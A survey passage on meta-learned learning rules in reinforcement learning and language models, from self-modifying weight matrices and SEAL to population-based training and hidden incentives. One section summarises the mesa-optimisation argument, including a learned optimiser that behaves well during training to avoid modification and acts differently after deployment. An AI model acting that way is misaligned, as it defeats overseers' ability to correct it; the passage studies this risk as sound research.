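DiscoRL's agents trained alone in environments whose rules did not change. In Luo and Li (2026), *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, the environment contains a teammate that is also learning, so each agent's updates alter what the other experiences. To separate their contributions, Luo and Li swap partners. If $J_{10}$ is the return of the trained agent with the original untrained teammate, $J_{01}$ the reverse, $J_{00}$ the return before training and $J_{11}$ the return after it, then

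$$J_{11} - J_{00} = (J_{10} - J_{00}) + (J_{01} - J_{00}) + (J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00}).$$

The last bracket is the gain that the agent and its partner achieve only together. In a navigation task, a team trained with Disco103 improved by 1.066 in total, but the first bracket was −0.119, meaning that the agent under study had become slightly worse with its original partner. All of the gain came from the partner and from the pair's adaptation to each other.

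After a short navigation run, MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, was ahead of Disco103, but with eight times as much training Disco103 led by 0.087 in team return. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored 18.49 with its own partner but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, and its agents got in each other's way much less often.

Live feedback from a learning teammate helped in one task and hurt in another. In a simulation of flocking in wind, Disco103 did much worse when its teammate learned from a separate copy of the environment. In navigation, having the teammate learn from a separate copy raised the completion rate with unfamiliar partners from 46% to 56%. Luo and Li describe several of these patterns as laws, which is too strong for results from a few simulated tasks. The results do suggest that a rule discovered with single agents can work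 with multiple agents, and that the team's score is a poor measure of whether it does.

### Update rules written as code

A language model can also propose a learning rule as a program. The outer controller then uses selection instead of a meta-gradient. It runs each program, measures how well agents learn, and prompts the model to revise or combine the better ones. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with others, including evolving a neural rule, on performance, interpretability, the amount of experience needed and training time. They noted that the field had almost no such comparisons before.

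In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write complete update rules. They banned standard ingredients, such as computing value predictions from later value predictions, to force the search away from known algorithms. Each candidate needed 25 training runs, five on each of five tasks, and one generation took 30 hours on four GPUs. With the best rule, the agent plans a few steps ahead in a learned model of the environment and trains its policy to imitate the plan.

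On five tasks outside the search, this rule won clearly on one, a swimming robot, where it scored 248 against 95 for PPO. On a two-legged walker it scored 1,604, far below PPO's 3,163 and SAC's 4,595. This was a lenient test of transfer, because the rule's internal constants were tuned in a separate stage that included the new tasks, and each score is the highest reached in a run, even though performance often fell afterwards. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms.

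*RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge et al., 2026) starts from working programs for SAC, PPO and DQN and lets a language model edit up to five components. The edited program beat its starting point on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with a median gain of 39.8% for SAC. With stronger public versions of SAC as the starting point, the median gain over nine tasks was 2.6%, so weak starting code accounts for much of the 39.8%. The final program is also the best of five candidates, apparently chosen on the same three seeds used for the reported score, which inflates the small gains.

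The advantage of code is that people can read it. Sixteen of the 17 best SAC programs replaced squared error with a loss that limits the effect of large errors, a change an engineer can understand and reuse. Three of four selected programs improved performance on most of the eight other tasks on which Li and colleagues tried them. The fourth improved performance on only two, and reading its code helped to explain why, as it contained step counts fixed for the length of its original run.

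Searches for update rules written as code can also be biased towards quick gains. Li and colleagues first train every candidate for 50,000 steps on one seed, then give only the promising ones 200,000 steps and finally a million. This takes about a fifteenth of the compute needed to train them all fully, but they acknowledge that it discards rules that start slowly and end well. If every candidate gets the full million steps, the same budget covers only 13 candidates. Searches run that way ended with scores about 10% lower on four SAC tasks but did better on both PPO tasks.

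A learned update rule needs to be tested on tasks that were not used in the search for it, whichever search method was used. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a task generator that hides the test datasets until an agent has finished developing its algorithm, and overwrites any changes the agent made to files it was not allowed to edit. The algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on those used in development.

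## Networks that contain their own learning rule

DiscoRL stores its learning rule in a separate network, so researchers can freeze the rule and train new agents with it. In other designs, the weights that make the predictions also determine how the network learns, so it is less obvious that two levels exist.

### A weight matrix that changes itself

In 1993 Schmidhuber described a recurrent network with extra outputs for changing its own weights. According to Ren and colleagues, the network received errors or rewards as inputs, so its changes could respond to feedback. But it had to address its weights one by one. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) replaced this with an update that can change the whole matrix in one operation.

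Their design grew out of fast weight programmers, in which a slow network with trained weights keeps rewriting the weights of a fast one. A third network could rewrite the slow one, and so on, but the network at the top would always have fixed weights. Irie and colleagues avoid this hierarchy by using a single matrix $W$. At each step, $W$ reads an input $x_t$ and produces four outputs:

$$y_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t).$$

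The function $\phi$ makes all entries of a vector positive and scales them to sum to 1. The output $y_t$ is the layer's ordinary output, from which the model makes its prediction. The other three control the change. The matrix processes the key $k_t$ and the query $q_t$, and the update moves its response to the key towards its response to the query:

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\phi(q_t),$$

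$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the step size between 0 and 1. In practice the matrix outputs four step sizes, one for each block of rows. The rows that produce $k_t$, $q_t$ and $\beta_t$ are also part of $W$, so each update also affects how the matrix will change itself next. Every change takes effect without an acceptance test, whereas some self-modifying programs undo changes that are not followed by higher reward.

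Limiting the step size doesn't guarantee stability here, because the target $v_t$ comes from the matrix that is changing. After an update, the gap between the two responses is

$$(v_t - \bar v_t)\,\big[\,1 + \sigma(\beta_t)\big(\phi(k_t)\cdot\phi(q_t) - \lVert\phi(k_t)\rVert^2\big)\big].$$

For $\phi(k_t) = (0.6, 0.4)$, $\phi(q_t) = (0.9, 0.1)$ and a step size of 0.5, the bracket equals 1.03. If the key and query kept these values, the gap would be about nineteen times as large after 100 steps. With a fixed target, a single step of the same size would close 26% of the gap. Irie and colleagues were initially unsure whether the process would remain stable over whole game episodes, but it did in their runs, with step sizes between 0.50 and 0.65.

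Outer training still supplies the starting matrix $W_0$, using gradient descent on the prediction loss or on a reinforcement learning loss. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes $W_0$ as encoding the "seed self-modification algorithm". The designers choose the update formula, $\phi$, the tasks and the loss. In the game experiments, the matrix returns to $W_0$ at the end of every episode.

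Those experiments trained one agent on six ProcGen games and tested it on new levels. The self-modifying agent had a normalised score of 20.0, against 15.3 for a version that couldn't change its weights. Resetting the matrix every 50 steps lowered the score to 16.1, so the agent needed its accumulated changes. DeltaNet, a fast weight programmer with fixed slow weights, scored 18.6. The self-modifying agent's 1.4-point lead over DeltaNet is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, so it is uncertain whether changing the slow weights as well helps.

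Results on image classification were similar. With one labelled example for each of five classes from Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, both systems reached 47.0%. In a harder test, the images switched partway from handwritten characters to Mini-ImageNet, and each correct label arrived one step late. After the switch, the self-referential matrix averaged 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. This fits the theory, because a matrix that can change how it adapts should be most useful when the task changes. But in many configurations, outer training stalled, leaving networks that improved their first guess for a new class but did not learn from the labels that followed.

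Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, explores self-referential systems without a hard-wired outer optimiser. His method, Fitness Monotonic Execution, gives more computing time to versions of a self-modifying network that perform better. This removes the gradient descent on $W_0$, but the designer still supplies the score and the rule for allocating time.

### Learning in the activations

A network can also learn while all its weights stay fixed. Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. After the $n$th reward $r$ from one machine, the player can update an estimate $m$ of its average payout by

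$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{r-m}{n}.$$

A recurrent network carries numbers, called activations, from one step to the next. It can store $m$ and $n$ in these activations and use its fixed weights to compute their updates. The activations are then the inner learner's parameters, and the weights contain its learning rule.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained networks to work this way in *RL²*. The network receives its last action and reward along with each new observation. Each training trial uses a newly drawn task and consists of several episodes. The network's activations carry over between the episodes of a trial but reset when the task changes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the trial, so the network can benefit from exploring in the first episode if this leads to more reward later.

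On slot-machine problems, the trained networks did about as well as hand-designed algorithms with theoretical guarantees, except on the largest problem, with 50 machines and 500 pulls, where they did noticeably worse. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the best hand-designed method, and it matched that method's performance. So the network could represent a better learning rule than the one the outer controller had found. In mazes seen through images, agents usually reached the target faster in the second episode, though they sometimes forgot where it was.

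### An inner optimiser with a different objective

The outer controller in RL² rewards good behaviour on the training tasks, whatever algorithm produces it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that this could produce a system with the wrong goal. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

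Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on varied tasks may favour a search procedure, because it can handle them with less stored detail than a long list of special-case responses. Training keeps whatever performs well rather than copying its own objective into the network, and many internal objectives can lead to the same actions on the training tasks. If the network later meets a situation in which those objectives lead to different actions, it may competently pursue one that nobody intended. They also describe a worse case, in which a mesa-optimiser that can model its training process and has an objective that extends beyond it could behave well to avoid modification, then act differently after deployment.

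Irie and colleagues cite this work when they acknowledge that nothing guarantees their matrix's changes will preserve the objective it was trained for. But this concern does not automatically apply to every network that learns in its activations. The slot-machine player could pick the machine with the higher estimate without searching over plans. It would still be a learner, but not clearly an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

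*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives experimental evidence that an agent's behaviour can diverge from its training objective. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a ProcGen platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin. The experiment didn't establish that the agent searches for actions that satisfy an internal objective, because a learned habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour.

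### Do transformers run optimisation algorithms in context?

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also adapt to examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. Researchers have tested whether they do so by running an optimisation algorithm. A small calculation explains why this is possible. Take the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$ over the examples in the input. One gradient step from $w = 0$ with step size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

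$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

A transformer's attention layer compares a query with the key of each earlier item, then sums the items' values, weighted by those comparisons. Linear attention, the simplest version, uses plain dot products as the weights. With $x$ as the query, $x_i$ as the keys and $\eta y_i$ as the values, it computes exactly the expression above. For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ with $\eta = 0.2$, both give 6 at $x = 3$, which is also the exact answer.

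In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues derived this equivalence and found that trained linear attention layers closely matched it on regression tasks. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues found that the predictions of trained transformers matched those of different standard estimators, depending on the model's depth and the noise in the data. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported that transformers converged more like Newton's method, which uses curvature, than like gradient descent. These results give good reason to think that small transformers trained on regression can carry out something like optimisation, though similar predictions alone don't show exactly which algorithm they use.

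The case is weaker for models trained on ordinary text. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared in-context learning in a language model with fine-tuning on the same examples. The two behaved differently. For instance, the order of the examples affected in-context learning, but it does not affect a gradient step taken over all the examples at once. This is evidence that in-context learning is not plain gradient descent, but it does not rule out other learned optimisers.

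The training tasks matter too. Kirsch describes transitions in transformers from memorising their tasks, to recognising which known task they face, to learning new ones. A model that only recognises known tasks can appear to learn quickly until it is given an unfamiliar one.

More recently, Behrouz and colleagues argued that attention performs regression by construction, because it averages stored values, weighting each by how closely its key matches the query. This describes what one layer computes, but a trained network could combine many such layers into quite different algorithms.

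Even a transformer that runs gradient descent on a regression loss is only minimising prediction error on its own input, which is very different from pursuing a goal in the world. The closest evidence for planning comes from recurrent game-playing agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with no built-in planner that was trained on the box-pushing game Sokoban. It found internal representations of future moves, and editing these changed what the agent did. The Sokoban experiments thus support the internal planning part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, and the CoinRun experiments support the mismatched goal part, but neither shows both in a single agent.

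### Nested Learning and Hope

Behrouz and colleagues order levels by how often their components update, taking one update on one data point as the unit of time. Component A is faster than component B if it updates more often, or if they update equally often but computing B's new state requires A's new state. Components that update equally often and don't depend on each other in this way share a level. A nested system is an ordered set of levels, each containing optimisation problems with their own objective, data and permitted parameter values.

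Under this ordering, the velocity in gradient descent with momentum belongs to the faster, inner level, although most engineers would regard it as part of the outer procedure that trains the weights. This is because the new weights depend on the new velocity, even though both change at every step. Behrouz and colleagues note that their levels describe an optimisation procedure, whereas classical multi-level optimisation arranges the problems themselves in a hierarchy.

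They claim formally that well-known architectures and optimisers fit this scheme as associative memories, which learn to map keys to values. In the simplest case, linear attention, the memory update $M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$ is one gradient step on the loss $-\langle M k_t, v_t\rangle$ with step size 1. The algebra is correct but gives the claim limited support, because any update $w' = w + u$ is a gradient step on the loss $-\langle w, u\rangle$, so we can describe every additive update as optimisation. That loss also has no minimum for a non-zero $u$. The scheme is therefore more convincing as a way to generate designs than as a discovery about existing ones.

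Hope, the main design, has two parts. One is a self-modifying version of Titans, an earlier model whose memory learns while it reads. Small networks produce the key $k_t$, the value $v_t$, the step size $\eta_t$ and a retention factor $\alpha_t$. Each of them, and the main memory, updates by

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) - \eta_t \nabla L(M_{t-1}; k_t, \hat v_t), \qquad \hat v_t = M_{t-1}(v_t).$$

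For each memory, the loss $L$ is the squared error between its response to the key and a target $\hat v_t$ that it generates itself. As in Irie and colleagues' matrix, the components that determine the learning rule change under that rule, and outer training sets their starting states. To allow parallel computation, the model splits the text into chunks and computes each chunk's gradients from the state at the start of that chunk.

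The second part, the continuum memory system, is a chain of ordinary network blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval $C$ accumulates error signals for $C$ steps and then updates. If new data overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one block that never updates after training.

The self-modifying part can become unstable if its step size is too large. If the memory is a single matrix, the key has length 1, $\alpha_t = 1$ and the target is fixed, each update multiplies the memory's old response to the key by $1 - 2\eta_t$ (with the gradient's factor of 2 absorbed into the loss). Repeated updates with $\eta_t$ above 1 therefore overshoot by growing amounts. The network sets $\eta_t$, and the published equations show no limit on it. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying module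 to images, adds a step-size control and proves that updates with this control are non-expansive, meaning that they don't magnify differences between memory states.

Behrouz and colleagues trained their models from scratch for the following comparisons. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight language and reasoning tasks, 760 million parameters | 50.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
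| Same tasks, 1.3 billion parameters | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Recalling facts from web pages (SWDE) | 71.4 | 60.8 | 65.9 |
| Recalling facts from regulatory documents (FDA) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| Finding one of several marked items in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope beat Titans in every row. It also beat the transformer on average reasoning accuracy, but did much worse on tasks that required exact recall from the input. Attention keeps every earlier item available, while Hope has to compress them. Behrouz and colleagues describe Hope as closing the gap on recall, which overstates the result given a 25-point difference on the regulatory documents. The tables also don't report the spread across training runs, so Hope's 0.6-point lead over Titans at the smaller size could be noise.

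Removing components one at a time gives some evidence for self-modification. When the projection that produces values could no longer change while reading, reasoning accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.1%. Removing the continuum memory reduced it to 57.3%. Fixing the query projection lowered accuracy to 57.4% but slightly improved language modelling, so not every adaptive part helped on both measures. (The paper's description of Hope already has a fixed query projection, which makes this last comparison hard to interpret.)

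The results on continual learning, the project's main aim, mostly concern the other half of the design, which updates parts of the network at different frequencies. Behrouz and colleagues took pretrained Llama models, made their feed-forward blocks update at several frequencies, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. These models kept ordinary attention and did not include the self-modifying module. In one test, a model had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from its input, one after the other. Without the added memory, the model lost most of what it had learned, while three extra memory levels almost restored its single-language performance. This supports updating at several frequencies, but doesn't show that a network benefits from changing its own learning rule.

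Independent testing has been limited. *HOPE* is an unofficial PyTorch reproduction, and according to its description, no official code or weights exist. It can help check whether the equations work in code, but at 30.6 million parameters it is too small to test whether the larger published Hope model, with 1.3 billion, beats a transformer of the same size.

Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* says Hope has "unbounded levels of in-context learning". If this refers to levels of update, it is wrong by the paper's own definition, because sorting Hope's finite number of components by frequency and dependence gives a finite number of levels. The claim makes more sense as a description of self-reference, since each update can affect the next one, indefinitely. Behrouz and colleagues are more careful about forgetting, which they say their work has not solved in general, because a memory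 of limited capacity must discard something.

### SEAL: a language model that writes its own training data

Hope's changes to its memories are hard for a person to read. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues instead have a language model write an instruction for changing itself. Their method, SEAL, calls this text a self-edit. It may contain new training examples, and in some tasks it also sets the learning rate and the number of training passes. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $C$ a passage it should learn. One cycle works as follows:

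1. The model generates several self-edits $e$ from $C$, for example lists of implications of the passage.
2. For each one, an inner step fine-tunes a copy of the model on $e$, giving new weights $\theta'$.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines the reward.
4. The outer step trains the original model to produce more self-edits like those that earned high reward.

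The outer controller and the inner learner both change $\theta$. The weights that store the model's knowledge also determine how it writes its next self-edit. The fine-tuning algorithm, the reward and the method for selecting self-edits stay fixed.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. When the model answered questions without seeing the passage, its accuracy was 32.7% before any update and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Adding implications that the model had written before outer training raised accuracy to 39.7%. After two rounds of outer training it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Much of the gain therefore came from restating the passage in several ways, and outer training added 7.3 points.

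In the other experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated self-edits specifying training settings and ways to transform the examples for visual puzzles from ARC. Its self-edits succeeded 72.5% of the time, against 20% before outer training. Zweiger and colleagues selected puzzles that the model could solve with suitable settings, and used only eight for testing. With five self-edits per puzzle, successes rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. The improvement is large but covers a very narrow range of tasks.

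When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for a series of passages, the model also became less accurate on earlier passages as new edits accumulated. This was partly because the reward measured only how well an edit taught the current passage, so it did not penalise damage to older knowledge. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* includes performance on both old and new tasks in the outer objective of a self-referential network, and a similar reward might help SEAL. However, each evaluation would require more compute, and scoring one self-edit already took 30 to 45 seconds.

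### What still separates the levels

Update frequency is the easiest boundary to measure, and it works well for RL², where activations change at every step and weights change only after many trials. But it doesn't separate the learning rule from the predictions in Irie and colleagues' matrix. All the rows of $W$ change together, and each new row depends on the previous matrix rather than on the other new rows, so the whole matrix is one level by Behrouz and colleagues' definition. The second level is the gradient descent on $W_0$, which runs much more slowly.

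The objective is a poor test for locating the boundary between the two levels. Nobody writes down an objective for the learner inside an RL² network, and we can attach a loss to any additive update after the fact. If the inner learner does have its own objective, it may match the outer one on every training task, though the difference could matter a great deal after deployment.

In these systems, the two levels are easier to distinguish by the evidence each one uses. The changes from $W_0$ to $W_t$ depend on the current sequence, whereas $W_0$ reflects results from many sequences. In SEAL, the model writes a self-edit from one passage, and the outer step uses scores on questions the model didn't see when writing it. These questions play a role similar to validation data in the bilevel form. An experimenter can also test the boundary between the levels by resetting the fast changes, as Irie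 and colleagues did every 50 steps, and checking which abilities remain.

The boundary between the two levels can disappear once outer training ends. If a deployed SEAL model kept applying self-edits, it would keep changing the weights that generate them, and no reward would correct the edits if they got worse. Operators could restore the separation by continuing to score each edit on questions withheld from the model, including questions about earlier passages.

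## Population-based training and the incentives it creates

Another way to judge a change to a learner is to train many learners side by side and compare them. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, built an outer controller on this comparison. In population-based training (PBT), every learner has its own weights and its own settings, such as the learning rate (another name for the step size). A typical cycle has four steps:

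1. Every learner trains by gradient descent, under its own settings, for a fixed interval.
2. The controller scores each learner on the measure the designers care about, such as its recent game scores.
3. Each learner in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random learner from the top 20%.
4. The controller multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training continues.

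The score need not be differentiable, and it can differ from the loss the learners minimise. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two weights that should both go to zero. The true score is $1.2 - (w_0^2 + w_1^2)$, but one learner can reduce only $w_0$ and the other only $w_1$. Each learner starts with both weights at 0.9 and, on its own, ends with a score of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the better one every four steps and then slightly changes its direction, they reach the maximum of 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

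In reinforcement learning, PBT outperformed random search with the same number of learners. Scores rose from 93% to 106% of human performance on DeepMind Lab's three-dimensional tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. Copying weights alone helped somewhat on DeepMind Lab, but copying weights and adjusting settings together worked best. Using PBT's final settings for a whole run did worse than letting the settings change, so part of the benefit came from changing them during training.

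Besides changing the settings, this controller can overwrite the inner learner's parameters by copying, whereas a step-size controller never changes them directly. It acts on a recent score, and the scoring method, the copying rule and the interval stay fixed. Jaderberg and colleagues call the result a two-timescale system, but the ratio between the two speeds is constant, so Borkar's theorem does not apply.

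### Why PBT prefers quick gains

PBT compares learners after each interval, so it tends to lower the learning rate too early, which brings a quick gain. Greedy step-size controllers trained on short runs do the same. Copying makes the mistake harder to undo, since it overwrites both the higher learning rate and the weights that rate produced.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, compared PBT with hand tuning on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Networks trained on a learning-rate schedule found by PBT reached 71.7% test accuracy, against 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Their variant of PBT, which selects some learners by how fast they improve, reached 76.5%. They assume that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

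A more sophisticated search does not remove the bias. Several variants replace the random changes with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next settings. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) found in *To be greedy, or not to be* that these variants tend to be greedier than the others. The theory behind them guarantees only that their returns approach those of the greedy schedule, although earlier papers had claimed that they converge to the optimal one.

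*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) uses several intervals at once. It splits 32 learners into four groups of eight, which copy and adjust every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps respectively. Learners can also move between groups. When a mediocre learner in a fast group scores below one from a slower group, it takes over that learner's weights and settings. In the opposite case, the learner in the slower group takes only the weights, so the fast group's low learning rates can't spread to it.

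The next table gives scores on five simulated robots, as interquartile means over seven runs. Standard PBT copied every million steps, and random search used 32 learners with fixed random settings.

| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
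| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT was ahead of random search after 50 million steps, but gained only 48 points over the next 950 million. By the end, it trailed random search on every robot except Hopper. Falling learning rates are only part of the reason. When Doulazmi and colleagues gave all learners the same fixed settings and let PBT copy only weights, PBT could still fall behind learners that never copied, because repeated copying had filled the population with near-duplicates clustered around the same mediocre solution.

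The margins in the last column are large partly because the baseline used a short interval. PBT with a longer interval usually beat random search too, though the best interval differed between robots. In the end, the new method matched or beat PBT with each single interval, and it learned faster on most robots. Its main practical advantage is therefore that users don't need to know the best interval beforehand.

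With only eight learners, four groups would be too small. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) instead uses a single population and changes the interval over time. The first interval is 1% of the training budget. When progress stalls, the method restarts with an interval twice as long. Half of the new population gets fresh random weights, and the other half gets the best old weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and mixed with noise. Shrinking the weights and adding noise keeps some of the earlier learning but lets training move away from the old solution.

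Across four image tasks and four robot tasks, one such run clearly beat five earlier variants with untuned intervals. With the best of four intervals chosen for each task, one variant, BG-PBT, did slightly but not significantly better than that run, and choosing the interval took four times the computation. Of the changes the team tried to the interval schedule, keeping the interval constant across restarts worked worst, so the longer intervals do seem to matter.

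### A learner that should ignore the future

In these robot tasks, designers want the learner to plan ahead, and PBT can make it too short-sighted. Sometimes designers want a short-sighted learner instead. For example, a news recommender should predict what its readers will click without changing the readers to make them more predictable. Training the system only on immediate results is one way to discourage such influence, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that PBT can undo this precaution without any change to the reward.

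Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this action and the previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. A learner that cares only about immediate reward should still defect, because it can no longer change its previous action.

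The inner learner has one parameter, which sets its probability of defecting and starts at a random value. It trains with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when good rewards follow it. The discount factor is zero, so only the immediate reward counts. Learning rates start between 0.01 and 1. For PBT, Krueger and colleagues used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and selected them by their reward on the last step of each interval.

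Learners trained without PBT almost never showed the unwanted behaviour. With PBT and a large population, they often failed the test by cooperating more often than they defected. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner that PBT can copy, and with shorter intervals, which give PBT more chances to copy it.

A short calculation shows why the two levels disagree. Let a learner cooperate with probability $p$ at every step. Its expected reward at any one step is

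$$p - \tfrac12 p - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12(p - 1).$$

The first $p$ comes from the previous action. REINFORCE credits the reward only to the current action, so its updates depend only on the term $-\tfrac12 p$ and lower $p$. PBT compares whole learners, each in the situation its own past actions created, so its comparison depends on the full expression, which rises with $p$. A learner with $p = 0.9$ scores −0.05 on average, and one with $p = 0.1$ scores −0.45. The second learner will therefore tend to copy the first, although REINFORCE pushes both towards defection.

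This happens even when PBT selects after every step. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners and no inner training, in which all of them cooperate until learner A switches to defecting. The table shows how the example plays out. After every step, the worst learner copies the best, and each learner stays in its own copy of the game.

| Step | A | B | The other three | Copying afterwards |
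|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | B copies A |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A copies B |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A copies a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | A copies a cooperator |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | B copies a cooperator |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | B copies a cooperator |
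| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | |

Defecting pays once, spreads to one other learner, and then dies out as the defectors meet the results of their own actions. (Krueger and colleagues write that the cycle repeats after the second step. By their copying rule it does not, since A and B are by then both defectors, and the outcome is better for cooperation than they suggest.)

They propose two mechanisms and test each separately. An outer controller may optimise over a longer horizon than the inner learner, or it may exploit a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago. To test the first mechanism alone, they replace PBT with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximises total reward over an interval. This produces cooperation only when the interval is longer than one step.

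To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer controller and used Q-learning, which keeps an average reward for each action. The learner ignored future rewards and took the action with the higher average, except in the 10% of steps when it explored. Even so, 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time, around 80–90% in the cases shown in detail. Whenever such a learner switched to defecting, it earned 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, so its average for defecting dropped and it switched back. Q-learning always learned to defect unless it started with a first state of cooperation and an invented memory of a bad reward for defecting. The experiment proves that the problem can occur without an outer controller, but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary Q-learning.

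The same effect appeared in a prediction task. A learner had to predict two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them raised the current error but made the other less variable at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not do this, but learners under PBT often did.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run one copy of the environment per learner and move each learner to the next copy at every step. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before PBT next compares scores. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner to enter that copy.

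In the calculation above, the first $p$ now belongs to another learner. Cooperating can only lower a learner's own score, so PBT and REINFORCE both favour defecting. In the example with five learners, A now moves after defecting to a copy where another learner cooperated, so it earns 1/2 again. The learner that moves into A's old copy cooperates and earns −1. It is now the worst of the five, so it copies a defector. Defection then spreads to the whole population.

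Swapping reduced undesirable behaviour to nearly the level seen without PBT in both the game and the prediction task, and it stopped every Q-learning run from settling into cooperation. It was least effective with 10 learners and selection after every step, when the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Copying may soon make such a small population uniform, leaving selection few differences to act on, but the experiments did not test this.

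The remedy failed in a simulated news service. The service had ten types of user and ten types of article, and a small network predicted which article a user would click. Showing an article type to users increased their interest in it, and users whose interests matched the top article became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 separate learners with 20 learners under PBT, which copied weights every ten steps according to accuracy. PBT changed no settings, so any difference between the two groups came from copying weights.

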